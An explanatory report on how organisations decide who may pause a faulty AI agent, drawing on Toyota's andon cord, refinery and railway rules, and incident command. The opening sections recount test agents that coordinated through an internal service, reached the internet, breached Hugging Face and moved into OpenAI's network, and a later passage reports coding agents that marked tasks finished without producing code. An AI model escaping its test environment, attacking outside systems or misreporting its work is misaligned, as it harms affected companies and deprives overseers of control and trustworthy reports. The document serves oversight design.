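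On 27 June the alert went to staff who were on duty, so the worker's problem of reaching somebody did not arise. They investigated and correctly identified the source, then judged that the run could continue. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning or said who would have made the final decision if they had advised stopping it. It has since promised to clarify who has the right to pause or end such activity and who approves restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

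Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but the agents found another way onto the internet the day after the tests resumed. The responders had repaired the service without understanding that agents were using it to work together, although colleagues had seen signs of this in late May. So on 5 July, the people with the power to stop the tests were not the people who knew part of the reason to stop them.

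The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the two events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection after it found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation, asked the company to revoke them, and learned that it already had. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

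Hugging Face's defence protected Hugging Face but left the agents running, and from 13 to 19 July they worked their way into OpenAI's internal network. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it started ending tests within hours, but a complete stop took longer. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the type of model mainly responsible. It then found one more copy running, which it shut down on 29 July. A retailer with one refund agent can expect to stop it sooner, provided it knows about every copy.

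Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, but drew them from OpenAI's own report. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the advice of 27 June and the response of 19 July. They found extensive activity that OpenAI had failed to notice. Perez relates that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

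OpenAI's two documents of 26 August also differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have".

### California's refinery rule

Oil refineries had to decide who may stop a dangerous process, and who may only ask for a stop, long before companies had to decide this for AI agents. On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe. The unit kept running while a crew tried to get at the leak, and after more than two hours the pipe burst. A cloud of flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All of them escaped. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

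In response, California adopted a rule that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the operator in charge order one. The rule has been in force since 2017 and also covers contractors' employees and partial shutdowns. Separately, any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury.

Letting the operator order the shutdown should make it much easier for a worker who sees a leak to reach someone who can act. An operator is on duty whenever the unit is running, so the worker does not have to reach a manager at home. The worker still has to convince the operator, but the operator can see the instruments and knows the process. The rule cannot ensure that the worker makes the recommendation or that the operator takes it seriously.

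California had a good reason not to let everyone order a shutdown, since stopping a refinery unit abruptly can itself cause an accident. Perez classes process plants among the systems that need a sequenced shutdown. Switching off refunds for an hour endangers nobody, so the retailer has less reason than a refinery to make its support worker ask for a shutdown. Its on-call engineer is also less qualified to decide than a refinery's operator in charge, because he does not know the refund policy.

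### A named deputy at every hour

If the product owner may be out of reach, the retailer can name a deputy for every hour of the week with full authority to pause refunds. The support worker then has one number to call. Suppose this cuts the time to reach someone from 35 minutes to 5. The total time falls to 35 minutes and the loss to $105,000, down $90,000. Toyota shortens the same step by having a team leader respond quickly to a worker's signal.

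Most of the remaining avoidable loss comes from the time it takes to convince the person with authority. A deputy from the engineering team may take longer than 15 minutes to convince, because he has to learn the refund policy over the phone. A written default would help, for instance that he switches the refunds off if he cannot find the promotion that explains them within five minutes.

Appointing a deputy helps when the person with authority is absent, but it does little else. At Knight, senior staff and the technology team were at work when the trades began, but they had no instructions about when to disconnect. At OpenAI on 27 June, the on-call staff answered the alert and investigated it. Adding another person to the rota would not have changed either case unless that person knew something the others did not.

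The rota also has to work in practice. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that security leaders often ask him who may turn off a faulty agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and how long it would take. He advises companies to record when they last tested the whole shutdown process outside business hours. He sells consulting on such questions, but the retailer can run this test itself by ringing the deputy one Saturday night and timing how long refunds take to stop.

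### Silence as a stop signal

Because a deputy can also miss a call, the retailer could set a time limit after which an unanswered report counts as an order to pause.

Railways have long treated silence this way. Railway rules of the late nineteenth century, the period of an 1898 rule book that Perez consulted for his history of stopping powers, told drivers to treat a missing signal as a danger signal where one normally stood. A lamp can go out or a signal can fall down, and a driver who took a missing signal as permission to proceed would be least protected when the equipment had failed. The automatic air brake applies the same idea. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts or the carriages come apart, the pressure drops and the brakes go on automatically.

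The retailer's rule might be that the engineer switches refunds off if nobody decides within 10 minutes of a report. With 10 minutes to notice the fault, 10 to wait and 5 to carry out the pause, the loss over those 25 minutes is $75,000. That is less than the $105,000 lost with the deputy, and the rule works even if the product owner never looks at her phone.

If a pause takes effect because nobody with authority responded, there may still be nobody available to lift it. Suppose the agent was working properly, but the engineer paused all of it at 9 p.m. and nobody with the right to restart it appeared until 8 a.m. The 11-hour pause would cost the retailer $220,000, more than it lost by waiting 65 minutes with a faulty agent. When the time limit runs out, it should therefore trigger the smallest pause that covers the reported problem, in this case refunds alone, and someone on call still needs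 to review that pause.

The clock should stop only when the product owner decides whether to pause the agent or let it continue. If she texts "looking into it" after nine minutes, the agent is still issuing refunds and the clock should keep running.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this by expecting paged teams to pause unless they can conclusively show that an alert is false, so doubt has the same result as silence. Goryachev dates a version of the rule to a letter that OpenAI sent to members of Congress on 2 September 2026, but the company had already published it in a post on 18 August. The post gives two 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity, and the paged teams then have their own 30 minutes. If both periods ran to the limit and the shutdown took 5 minutes, the whole process would take 65 minutes, the same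 as when the support worker has to ask. Both periods are upper limits, and many alerts may be handled much faster.

OpenAI also lets the people it pages end an experiment before the 30 minutes have passed. It is building software to end tests automatically if those people do not respond within a short time, which is a strict application of the railway rule, and it says its goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. It also claims that the current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that estimate is probably generous because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail.

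Such a rule has limits in both earlier cases. If Knight had treated its first email as a report and allowed 30 minutes for an answer, it would have disconnected the system at about 8:31 a.m., an hour before the market opened. If the 30 minutes had started only at the opening, Knight would have lost roughly $300 million in that time, at its average rate of loss. The time limit has to depend on how much each minute costs, so a limit that suits an AI laboratory may be far too long for a trading firm.

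The alert of 27 June raises a different problem, because whether an alarm is false depends on what people think it is about. The monitoring tool had correctly detected agents using an internal service in a way that nobody had intended. But staff looking for an outside attacker could reasonably have called the alert a false alarm once they traced the activity to the company's own test. Similarly, the retailer's engineer might check whether the payment system is working, find that it is, and close the support worker's report. The rule should state explicitly that he has to check whether the refunds follow the policy.

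### A written reason for refusing

A company could require a manager who wants the agent to keep running after a report to write down why in a sentence or two, with her name and the time. At the retailer, the product owner first thinks the refunds look like a promotion. To write that down properly she has to name the promotion, and when she looks for it she finds there isn't one. This takes a few minutes and may well be quicker than the 15 minutes of questions it replaces.

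Requiring a manager to write down the reason for a decision helps less when the reason is plausible but wrong. OpenAI could have written that it was launching the GPT-4o update because the tests looked good and users seemed to like it, and writing this down would not have changed the decision. If the note had also recorded what the testers noticed, it might have helped the staff who monitored the launch over the weekend, because they would have known where to look.

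A written reason would probably have been most useful at OpenAI on 27 June. The staff who let the test continue knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the same service eight days later did not grasp what that meant. A short note explaining why the run could continue and what the agents were doing would have given them the missing fact before the tests resumed.

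Nobody at Knight refused anything, so a requirement to put refusals in writing would have produced no record. The requirement needs a time limit to cover people who don't respond. Refusals should also expire. If the product owner decides at 9:15 to keep refunds on, and ten more customers have received money for worn shoes by 9:30, she should have to decide again.

Some managers will pause the agent to avoid writing a reason. The retailer can afford a few such pauses, because pausing the agent needlessly for an hour costs a ninth as much as leaving it running for an hour when it should be paused. A company whose agent orders medicines for hospital wards would have to set the rule more carefully, because a needless pause could leave a patient without treatment.

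## How does Toyota's cord work, and what carries over to AI agents?

Toyota's assembly lines combine two of the remedies available to the retailer. A person on duty answers every report, and work stops after a set time unless somebody has solved the problem. A worker pulls a cord or presses a button to raise the signal, called an andon after a Japanese paper lantern, and a light and a sound alert a team leader.

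When a Toyota worker signals a problem, the team leader first has some time to deal with it, and the line stops only if that fails. People usually leave out this step. Torque News quotes a LinkedIn post in which every worker, down to a 22-year-old who started last month, may stop the whole production line. *Andon*, a page in Toyota UK's magazine, describes a signal that automatically halts production. When a reader objected that Toyota's Kentucky plant had written the opposite, Toyota UK explained the team leader's role and said both descriptions were essentially correct.

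A company that copies the simple story of Toyota's cord gives its staff an emergency stop, so every doubtful case halts the work. Copying what Toyota actually does costs more at the start, because someone has to be free to respond when staff raise a concern.

### From the pull to the stop

In *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, based on a four-year study of more than 40 plants, Spear and Bowen (1999) describe a worker in Georgetown, Kentucky, who installs the right front seat of a Camry. The job has seven tasks and takes 55 seconds, during which the car moves through a stretch of floor marked off in tenths. The fourth task should end at 31 seconds, so if he is still on it when he passes the sixth mark at 33 seconds, he and his team leader both know that he has fallen behind.

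Toyota expects him to ask for help at once. Many managers elsewhere find this odd, Spear and Bowen write, because they encourage workers to try to solve a problem alone first. After the pull, events run in this order:

1. The number of his workstation lights up on a board above the line, and a tune plays.
2. The team leader reads the number and goes there. The line keeps moving.
3. If the two of them solve the problem in time, one of them pulls the cord again. The light goes out, and the line has never stopped.
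4. If they don't, the line stops when the car reaches a fixed position, the point where one complete work cycle ends.
5. Once they have solved the problem, another pull restarts the line.

The time between the pull and the stop is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, a handbook by Liker and Meier, as cited in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). The line also stops if the team leader never arrives, according to Gemba Academy, a training company. A missing response therefore has the same result as a failed repair, as it does under the railway rule.

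This gives the worker a right somewhere between reporting and pausing. He can trigger a pause without asking anyone, but it doesn't take effect immediately. The team leader can cancel it without a manager's permission, but only by solving the problem before the car reaches the fixed position. If the team leader ignores the light, the line stops.

If help takes longer than the 55-second cycle, Toyota investigates the delay as well as the fault. Spear and Bowen list possible causes: the signal was ambiguous, the helper had too many other calls, or the helper wasn't good enough at solving problems. At the retailer, that would mean asking both why the agent refunded worn shoes and why it took 35 minutes to reach the product owner.

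### What keeps a pull cheap

The average cost of pulling the cord is the team leader's time plus the cost of a line stop multiplied by the chance that the leader doesn't settle the problem before the line stops. If a stop costs $1,000 and team leaders settle 19 out of 20 pulls in time, the average pull costs $50 in stoppages. If they settle only half, it costs $500, and managers will soon want workers to pull the cord less often.

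Stopping at a fixed position makes stops less disruptive. Everyone on the line is between jobs, so nobody has to leave a bolt half tightened and remember it later. Interrupting a task partway could create new defects. Stopping at a common point also keeps the workstations in step, which is one of the reasons given in a Toyota booklet that Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) discusses. Restarting still takes time. Liker and Meier compare it to cars at a traffic light, which don't all move off together when it turns green.

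Toyota also limits how far a stop spreads. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, a long line is divided into segments with a buffer of a few cars between them, no more than about ten minutes' worth in total. When one segment stops, the next can work through that buffer, so a brief stop may affect only one part of the line.

Small teams raise the chance that help arrives in time. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012), written after a visit to a Toyota plant, reports one team leader for every eight workers, while AllAboutLean, a site on manufacturing methods, reports one for every four or five. The figures need not conflict, because Spear and Bowen found that Toyota sizes a team by the problems it expects, the help its members need and the leader's skill. The leader keeps some time free and can take over a workstation when someone is away.

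Each worker also has one named helper. Spear and Bowen warn that in a plant where any supervisor may answer any call, "when something is everyone's problem it becomes no one's problem." The helper has a helper too, and in some Toyota plants the chain runs through three, four or five people up to the plant manager. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) recalls that Taiichi Ohno, who designed much of the system, had a rule that people who answer the signal must go when it flashes.

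Liker and Meier advise companies not to install the cord until they have this support. Lean Blog mentions hospitals whose "stop the line" schemes for patient safety sent reports to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. The support worker who messaged a supervisor who had gone home was in much the same position.

### How often workers pull

Published counts of pulls vary a great deal, even for a single plant.

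| Plant | Pulls | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | A BBC report of February 2007 |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 5,000 a day | The plant's online tour |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | The same BBC report |

The BBC report is *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), and the online tour appears in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* (Miller). The tour's 5,000 pulls a day come to 25,000 over a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. The plant may have counted differently or at a different time, and neither source explains how its figure was obtained. At 2,000 cars a day, the higher figure means two or three pulls per car.

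Either count of daily pulls is too high for every pull to stop the plant. If each of 5,000 pulls stopped it for one minute, the stops would total 83 hours a day. Nobody has given a reliable number for the actual stops. Miller says he doesn't know how often Toyota's lines stop, and Lean Blog reports from the 2012 visit only that workers pulled almost constantly and the line rarely stopped. According to Miller, Ohno thought a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

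A low count of pulls is hard to interpret for the same reason. Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had a thousand times fewer pulls than Georgetown, but it can't have had that many fewer problems. Schifferes blamed the low count on generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

### The same signal at GM, NUMMI and Ford

For most of its history, General Motors ran on the opposite rule. Everybody at GM knew that the line could never stop, according to a transcript of the US radio programme This American Life quoted on the blog inks. Managers assumed that workers who could stop it would do so all the time to avoid work. Cars therefore kept moving with parts missing, and hundreds of badly assembled ones filled the lots outside, where GM had to repair them before sending them to dealers.

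In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint venture, NUMMI, in Fremont, California. Toyota ran the plant day to day and introduced its cord there. This American Life describes how one of the worst car plants in America turned around under Toyota's methods, and how slow GM was to use them elsewhere. Lean Blog (2015) gives GM more credit, arguing that it learned many of the lessons, though not enough to save it from bankruptcy.

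NUMMI shows that American car workers would use such a signal when the people around them responded to it. It can't show how much the cord contributed, because Toyota changed the design of jobs, the teams and the supply of parts at the same time. Not everyone who worked there admired the result. *'This American Life' on Auto Workers*, in Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, objects that the system cut jobs into more repetitive pieces and put workers under more stress. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (Adler, Goldoftas and Levine, 1997) reports that the US workplace safety agency cited NUMMI in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomics. The right to stop the line over a loose seat evidently did not give workers control over how hard the job was on them.

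Ford's case isolates the cord's effect better, because the hardware at Dearborn was similar to Toyota's. Ford had also worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years, and it created team leaders with no workstation of their own so that someone could respond when a worker pulled the cord. Liker told Lean Blog that Ford's finance department then announced it would compare the plant with a sister plant that had no such team leaders, and that the role might be cut if the comparison didn't show its value. Liker thinks Ford's old culture prevailed and that the new approach would have worked given time, though he admits he can't prove it.

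The retailer could easily repeat Ford's mistake. A person who keeps Friday evenings free to answer reports about the agent looks idle most weeks, and the money they save doesn't appear in any sales figure. A finance team that compares the retailer's support desk with one that has no such person will find the second desk cheaper until refunds go wrong one evening.

Ford had signals on its lines long before it copied Toyota. A 1931 account on Michel Baudin's blog (2013) describes Ford's Dearborn shops, where the signals went to a control room. When a bell rang, a man at a desk watched a clock until a green light went dark, then sounded a siren and restarted the conveyor. Toyota puts its signal board on the shop floor, where supervisors can see it. Most companies that run AI agents have a setup more like Ford's, with dashboards for engineers who have never read the policies the agents apply,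 such as the refund policy.

### Taking a product off sale

Amazon reportedly has a version of the cord that lets customer-service staff take a product off sale when complaints suggest that something is wrong with it. *Customer Service Andon Cord*, from International Six Sigma, a firm that sells training courses, links the idea to Jeff Bezos's 2012 letter to Amazon's shareholders. This retelling by an admirer is weak evidence of how the practice works from day to day. Anyone who wanted to copy it would need to know which staff may withdraw a product, after how many complaints, and who puts it back on sale.

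Withdrawing a product from sale resembles pausing refunds more closely than stopping a car line does. Suppose three customers tell the shoe retailer's support staff that the sole has come off the same model of boot. If a support worker takes that boot off sale, every other shoe keeps selling. She needn't know why the soles come off, and a customer who wanted the boot can come back the next day. The withdrawal applies to every customer at once, so the check comes after the pause, whereas Toyota's team leader tries to prevent the line from stopping. Withdrawing the boot does not stop pairs already on their way to customers.

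### A queue as the agent's fixed position

On a car assembly line, a conveyor carries each car to the next stopping point. The retailer has to build its own stopping point, most obviously just before the money leaves. When the support worker raises the signal, every refund the agent grants goes into a queue instead of to the payment provider, while the agent keeps taking orders. A queued refund is complete except for the payment, so the retailer can release or cancel it without leaving anything half done.

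| On the assembly line | At the retailer |
|---|---|
| A worker pulls the cord | The support worker presses a button beside the chat |
| The board shows the workstation's number | The shift leader's screen shows the chat and the rule it breaks |
| The car moves on to the fixed position | Refunds wait in the queue while sales go on |
| The leader solves the problem and pulls the cord again | The shift leader finds nothing wrong and releases the queue |
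| The line stops | The refund tool goes off and staff handle refund requests |
| The team looks for the cause | Engineers find out why the agent ignored the 30-day limit |

The team leader's counterpart is whoever leads the support shift that evening. She knows the refund policy, is already at work, and doesn't need an engineer once the button exists, but she needs time free from answering chats herself. If she can't settle the question, she calls the product owner, the next person in her chain. A shared message channel with forty members would lack the named helper that Toyota requires.

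The retailer should be stricter than Toyota and start the queue when the support worker presses the button, not when the window closes. A car with a badly fitted seat stays in the plant while the team leader walks over, but refunds cost the retailer $3,000 for every minute they keep going out. If the support worker notices the fault after 10 minutes and the queue takes effect within a minute, the loss is at most $33,000, compared with $45,000 when she could order a pause herself but the engineer needed 5 minutes to carry it out. A false alarm would do little harm, since sales continue and customers generally wait days for a refund to reach their bank anyway.

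If the agent still tells customers that it has granted their refunds once the queue is on, the retailer may have to honour refunds that it then cancels, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misinformed a passenger. The agent's instructions therefore have to change when the queue switches on, and the agent should tell customers that a person will check their request. An engineer has to write the new instructions in advance, because nobody will write them well in the first minute after the switch.

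How quickly help must come depends on how many refunds the shift leader can sort. If the average refund is $100, the fault adds about 30 wrong ones a minute, so the queue holds 300 after 10 minutes. She can't read 300 chats, but she can sort the queue by purchase date and cancel every refund on an order more than 30 days old, because the policy allows no exceptions there. Refunds for worn shoes bought last week will take longer, since somebody has to read what the customer wrote. Ten minutes is probably a reasonable window for her to decide whether the signal was right, and she can sort the refunds after that.

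If she hasn't decided by then, the refund tool should switch off and the queue should stay where it is. Software that waits too long for an answer often does the reverse. It may drop the hold and carry on, or send the request again. On Toyota's line an unanswered signal stops the car, and the retailer should test that an unanswered signal stops refunds from being paid.

### Where the comparison fails

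The first difficulty is speed. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which is within the 5 to 30 seconds that Toyota gives a nearby team leader to respond. For actions like these, the fixed position has to be in place permanently.

The retailer could hold every refund for 15 minutes before paying it. If the support worker notices the fault after 10 minutes and her signal freezes the queue a minute later, none of the faulty refunds have been paid. The loss falls from $33,000 to almost nothing, but every honest customer's refund starts 15 minutes later. The hold only stops refunds issued in the 15 minutes before the freeze. If she needs two hours to notice, it saves $45,000, and about $318,000 has already been paid out.

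A delay works for refunds, supplier payments, bulk emails and large changes to customer records. Knight Capital's orders, however, would have been of little use to its customers after 15 minutes in a queue, because prices would have moved. When an agent has to act at once, the company needs to limit the agent's total activity, for example by capping the money it may move in an hour.

An agent's finished actions are harder to reverse than a badly built car is to fix. GM's lots full of faulty cars were expensive, but GM still owned the cars and could fix them before anyone drove one. The retailer no longer has the money it sent to customers. To get it back, the retailer has to ask people who did nothing wrong, and many of them will refuse or shop elsewhere.

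The worker who fits the seat sees every car that passes his workstation and can check the work against seven tasks, each with a set time. One agent serves so many customers that nobody at the retailer sees every chat, and the support worker just happened to read three in a row. A fault in the agent's instructions can also affect many conversations at once, so twenty support workers may press the button within five minutes for the same reason. The shift leader needs software that groups those signals, or she will spend the window opening the same complaint twenty times.

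In this respect, an agent is more like a machine than a worker, and Toyota treats machines differently. Lean Blog explains that the equipment on Toyota's automated lines can detect an abnormality and stop itself. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, likewise describes machine sensors that switch on the andon without anybody pulling a cord. The retailer could do the same with a rule that starts the queue whenever the agent grants a refund on an order more than 30 days old. This rule would have caught most of Friday's fault at the first refund. It would not catch a refund for worn shoes bought last week, so the support worker's button is still necessary.

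Some software developers let the agents raise the signal. In *The Factory Must Grow (Part III)*, Hayashi describes coding agents that marked about a dozen tasks as finished over two weeks without producing any code. He now lets any agent write "halt" to a file when it detects a risk to the whole system. The program that assigns the work then starts nothing new until a person clears the halt. Agents used this several times in the first week, and he says a false stop takes five minutes and means repeating one task.

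This is one developer's report on his own project, where a stopped agent leaves no customer waiting. Hayashi's software also checks whether any code has changed, and abandons a task if none has, so he doesn't rely on what the agents write about themselves. The retailer's agent would need the same kind of outside check, because an agent working from a wrong version of the refund policy would have no reason to flag refunds that fit that version.

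A signal that people raise also needs checking, because they may stop using it. *Andon Cords in Development Teams* (Ayers and Cohen, 2019) describes a software team whose members typed "Andon" into a chat channel when they needed help, which set off a red light and an inflatable dancing figure in their office. After two weeks, they were using it an average of 0.4 times a day. About two months in, they had stopped, out of embarrassment or reluctance to interrupt, and the average time a piece of work spent in progress had risen from three days to eleven. The team noticed that it had stopped using the signal only when it saw that this average had reached an all-time high.

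The retailer should likewise watch for long periods when nobody presses the button beside the chat. After two months without a press, a manager could show a support worker a test conversation containing a plainly wrong refund and see whether she presses the button, and how long the shift leader takes to come.

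## How does incident command settle who decides during an emergency?

The shift leader who responds to the support worker's button can handle most signals herself. When she can't, the engineers, the product owner and an executive may all become involved, and each has some claim to decide what happens to the agent. Fire services had the same problem when several of them fought one fire. They responded with the Incident Command System, which puts one person, the incident commander, in charge until the emergency is over, whatever that person's usual rank. Software companies have since adapted the system to outages.

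### Why California's fire services needed it

After deadly wildfires in Southern California in 1970, the state and its fire departments formed a joint programme called FIRESCOPE, according to *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* says that, at the time, too many people reported to one supervisor and each agency organised its response differently.

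*Incident Command System (ICS) Overview for Executives/Senior Officials* (2013), a course text, reports that investigators who reviewed case histories rarely traced problems to a shortage of resources or a failure of tactics, and far more often to inadequate management. The text promotes ICS, but Knight Capital's trading failure fits the finding.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now teaches the system for emergencies of every kind. FEMA's *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019) traces how the system spread from fighting wildfires to a national standard, which the federal government created after a presidential directive in 2003. The journal article *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that successive revisions simplified the system so much that critical management functions weakened.

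### Where a commander's authority comes from

Incident command puts someone in charge from the start. According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, part of an online course, the first responder to arrive must assume command and size up the situation, even if a more senior officer will take over later.

During the response, everyone else reports to and takes work from only one supervisor, and stops reporting to their everyday boss. FEMA explains that the emergency structure is deliberately unrelated to the ordinary one because differing job titles and hierarchies had confused earlier responses. At the retailer, the on-call engineer therefore follows the commander's instructions about refunds even if the product owner tells him something else.

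A commander's authority may come with the job, as it does for a fire chief at a burning house. Otherwise someone has to delegate it, ideally in writing. In private industry, the chief executive does this. FEMA's sample letter gives the commander "full authority and responsibility" within the organisation's policy. It also sets financial limits and names the person the commander answers to and that person's stand-in. The chief executive remains responsible for the outcome.

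Under the FEMA guide for senior officials, an executive maintains control of an incident by setting the policy, priorities and constraints and handing them to a qualified commander. After that, she stays informed and makes sure the commander acts responsibly.

The retailer's letter could fit on half a page. It might let the commander on duty switch off any of the agent's tools, or the whole agent, and accept up to $100,000 in lost sales before calling the chief executive. If a full pause loses $20,000 in sales an hour, that limit allows five hours. Without a figure, a commander at 9 p.m. has to guess the company's limit and will probably call someone to find out.

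Under FEMA's scheme, a safety officer who works under the commander also has emergency authority to stop or prevent unsafe acts during the response. The rule is to have one commander, but when no single organisation has the authority or resources to manage an emergency, several can form a "unified command" and approve its objectives jointly. A retailer whose software vendor and payment provider both had to act might need that arrangement, but it can avoid it by keeping its own refund switch.

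### The software version

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, based their process on the firefighters' system. PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call staff, adapted its own from the US national version. Both companies publish their handbooks.

Google's *Managing Incidents* separates four roles:

| Role | What the person does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Decides, assigns the work and keeps the overall picture | Chooses whether to stop refunds or the whole agent |
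| Operations lead | Makes the changes, with a team that alone may touch the system | Switches off the refund tool |
| Communications lead | Updates colleagues, executives and the public | Tells support staff what to say to customers |
| Planning lead | Handles longer-term matters, such as arranging handovers and tracking changes to undo later | Keeps a list of everything switched off |

The commander holds every role they have not delegated, so in a small company one person may begin with all four roles. Google illustrates the danger with a fictional engineer who is too busy repairing a failing service to tell anyone what she is doing. A colleague she has never spoken to makes his own change, which crashes the last working servers.

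The commander need not be senior or an engineer. Under PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, even an intern can qualify with the training, involvement in at least two major incidents and a rough knowledge of how the company's services fit together. Once on the call, the commander outranks everyone. Commanders give each task to a named person with a time limit and don't investigate or repair anything themselves. They never ask "Can someone...", because everyone then waits for somebody else.

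PagerDuty also lets commanders consult others without holding up a decision. The commander states a plan and asks whether there are any strong objections. If there are none, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the commander listens and may change the plan, but has the final say. PagerDuty tells commanders that a wrong decision is better than none, which suits outages where most steps can be undone but is poor advice for irreversible steps such as deleting a database.

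If OpenAI's 30-minute rule included an incident commander, that person would decide when the three paged teams disagree. A rota naming the commander for each hour would also meet the NCSC's advice to settle in advance who can stop an agent.

### What an executive has to say to overrule

PagerDuty uses the term "executive swoop" for a senior manager joining an incident call and overriding the commander. The commander then asks, "Do you wish to take over command?" If the executive says yes, the commander tells everyone on the call that the executive is now in command. If the executive says no, the commander asks them to stop interrupting and may remove them from the call, even if they are the chief executive.

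The question leaves the executive's power intact but makes her use it openly, so she can no longer give one order and leave somebody else with the consequences. It also spares the engineer from choosing between two bosses. If he had to choose, he would probably obey the one who decides his pay.

One weakness of PagerDuty's approach is that it asks commanders for training and experience but would hand command to any executive who agrees to take it. Under FEMA's stricter rule, a commander keeps authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or someone removes the commander for good reason. For the retailer, the sensible combination is to let an executive take command only if she is on the list of trained commanders, or to let her replace the commander with someone who is.

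It also seems unlikely that a support shift leader would remove the chief executive from a call just because a handbook allows it. PagerDuty, describing its own rules, says such clashes are rare, so it is unclear how often a commander has actually removed an executive. The chief executive's letter should therefore say in advance that the rule applies to her too.

Executives more often ask for information. In PagerDuty's example, an executive asks for a spreadsheet of affected customers, and the commander replies that the team can either produce the list or fix the incident, and that the incident comes first. The team also postpones arguments over how serious the incident is. It assumes the most serious level the incident might be and corrects the label afterwards.

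### Friday evening with a commander

Suppose the retailer has adopted these rules and trained a few people, including the engineer and the support shift leader. The fault begins at 8:40 p.m. and costs $3,000 a minute.

| Time | What happens | Lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40 | The agent starts refunding worn shoes | $0 |
| 8:50 | The support worker finishes the third chat and rings the on-call engineer | $30,000 |
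| 8:53 | The engineer declares an incident and asks the shift leader to take command | $39,000 |
| 8:55 | The shift leader decides to stop refunds and keep sales running | $45,000 |
| 9:00 | The engineer confirms that no more refunds are going out | $60,000 |
| 9:25 | The product owner joins the call and objects | $60,000 |
| 9:40 | An executive joins and wants refunds back on | $60,000 |
| 10:00 | The shift leader hands over command and goes home | $60,000 |

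The loss is $135,000 less than when the engineer waited for the product owner's approval, and $15,000 more than if the support worker could pause refunds alone. Most of the saving comes from letting the engineer act once he is sure that the situation counts as an incident, even if he isn't sure that the agent is faulty.

Google declares an incident if the problem needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour's concentrated work has not solved it. The refunds meet the first condition because the engineer can't judge them without someone who knows the policy. It is less clear that they meet the second, since customers can see their refunds but nothing looks wrong to them, and few will complain.

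The engineer passes command to the shift leader so that he can work on the switch. She must choose between stopping refunds and pausing the whole agent, knowing only that three refunds broke the policy. She stops refunds and gives a colleague five minutes to check recent orders for unauthorised discounts. Pausing everything for that long would have cost at most about $1,700, so a more cautious commander could reasonably have done that. Google recommends such blunt measures early on because responders can apply them before anyone understands the cause.

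It takes as long as before to reach the product owner, but this time refunds are already off. She still suspects a promotion, and she points out that customers with valid claims are now getting nothing. This is new to the commander, who changes the plan so that support staff handle refunds under $50 by hand. If the product owner had been on the call at 8:55, the shift leader would still have made the decision after listening to her.

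The executive first asks how many customers have received money they weren't owed. With refunds off, the team has time to find out, so the commander gives the question to the communications lead and promises an answer by 10 p.m. Then the executive tells the engineer to turn refunds back on because complaints are arriving. The commander asks whether she wants to take command. If she does, everyone on the call knows the restart is her decision, and if she declines, refunds stay off.

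At 10 p.m. the support shift ends. Google requires the outgoing commander to tell the successor "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stay on the line until the successor firmly accepts. FEMA requires a briefing and a notice to everyone involved. The night manager who takes over needs to know that refunds are off, that staff are paying small ones by hand, that the standby copy of the agent must stay disabled, and which of the product owner's objections are still open. If the shift leader went home without a handover, the engineer might reasonably conclude at 10:15 that the emergency was over.

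### When nobody declares

A commander has no power until somebody declares an incident. Google's *Incident Response* describes a problem with Google Home speakers in 2017. On 22 May, an on-call developer happened to look at a traffic graph and saw that speakers were fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release of the new software, which had reached 25% of users.

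His colleagues wrongly attributed the traffic to a known bug, asked for more server capacity and resumed the release. By 31 May customers were getting error messages whenever they spoke to the speaker, and another increase in capacity hid the problem again. The release reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. The support team gave the bug the highest priority on Sunday, and a manager ended the problem at 3:33 p.m. by raising capacity once more.

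Nobody declared an incident during those thirteen days. The developer had the authority to stop the release and used it on the first day, so a lack of authority was not the problem. Each later step looked like ordinary repair work, and no one person was responsible for asking whether the release should be running at all. Google concludes that it should have postponed the release until it knew the cause. It also says that managed incidents end sooner, but this claim rests on its own experience, and declared incidents may differ from undeclared ones.

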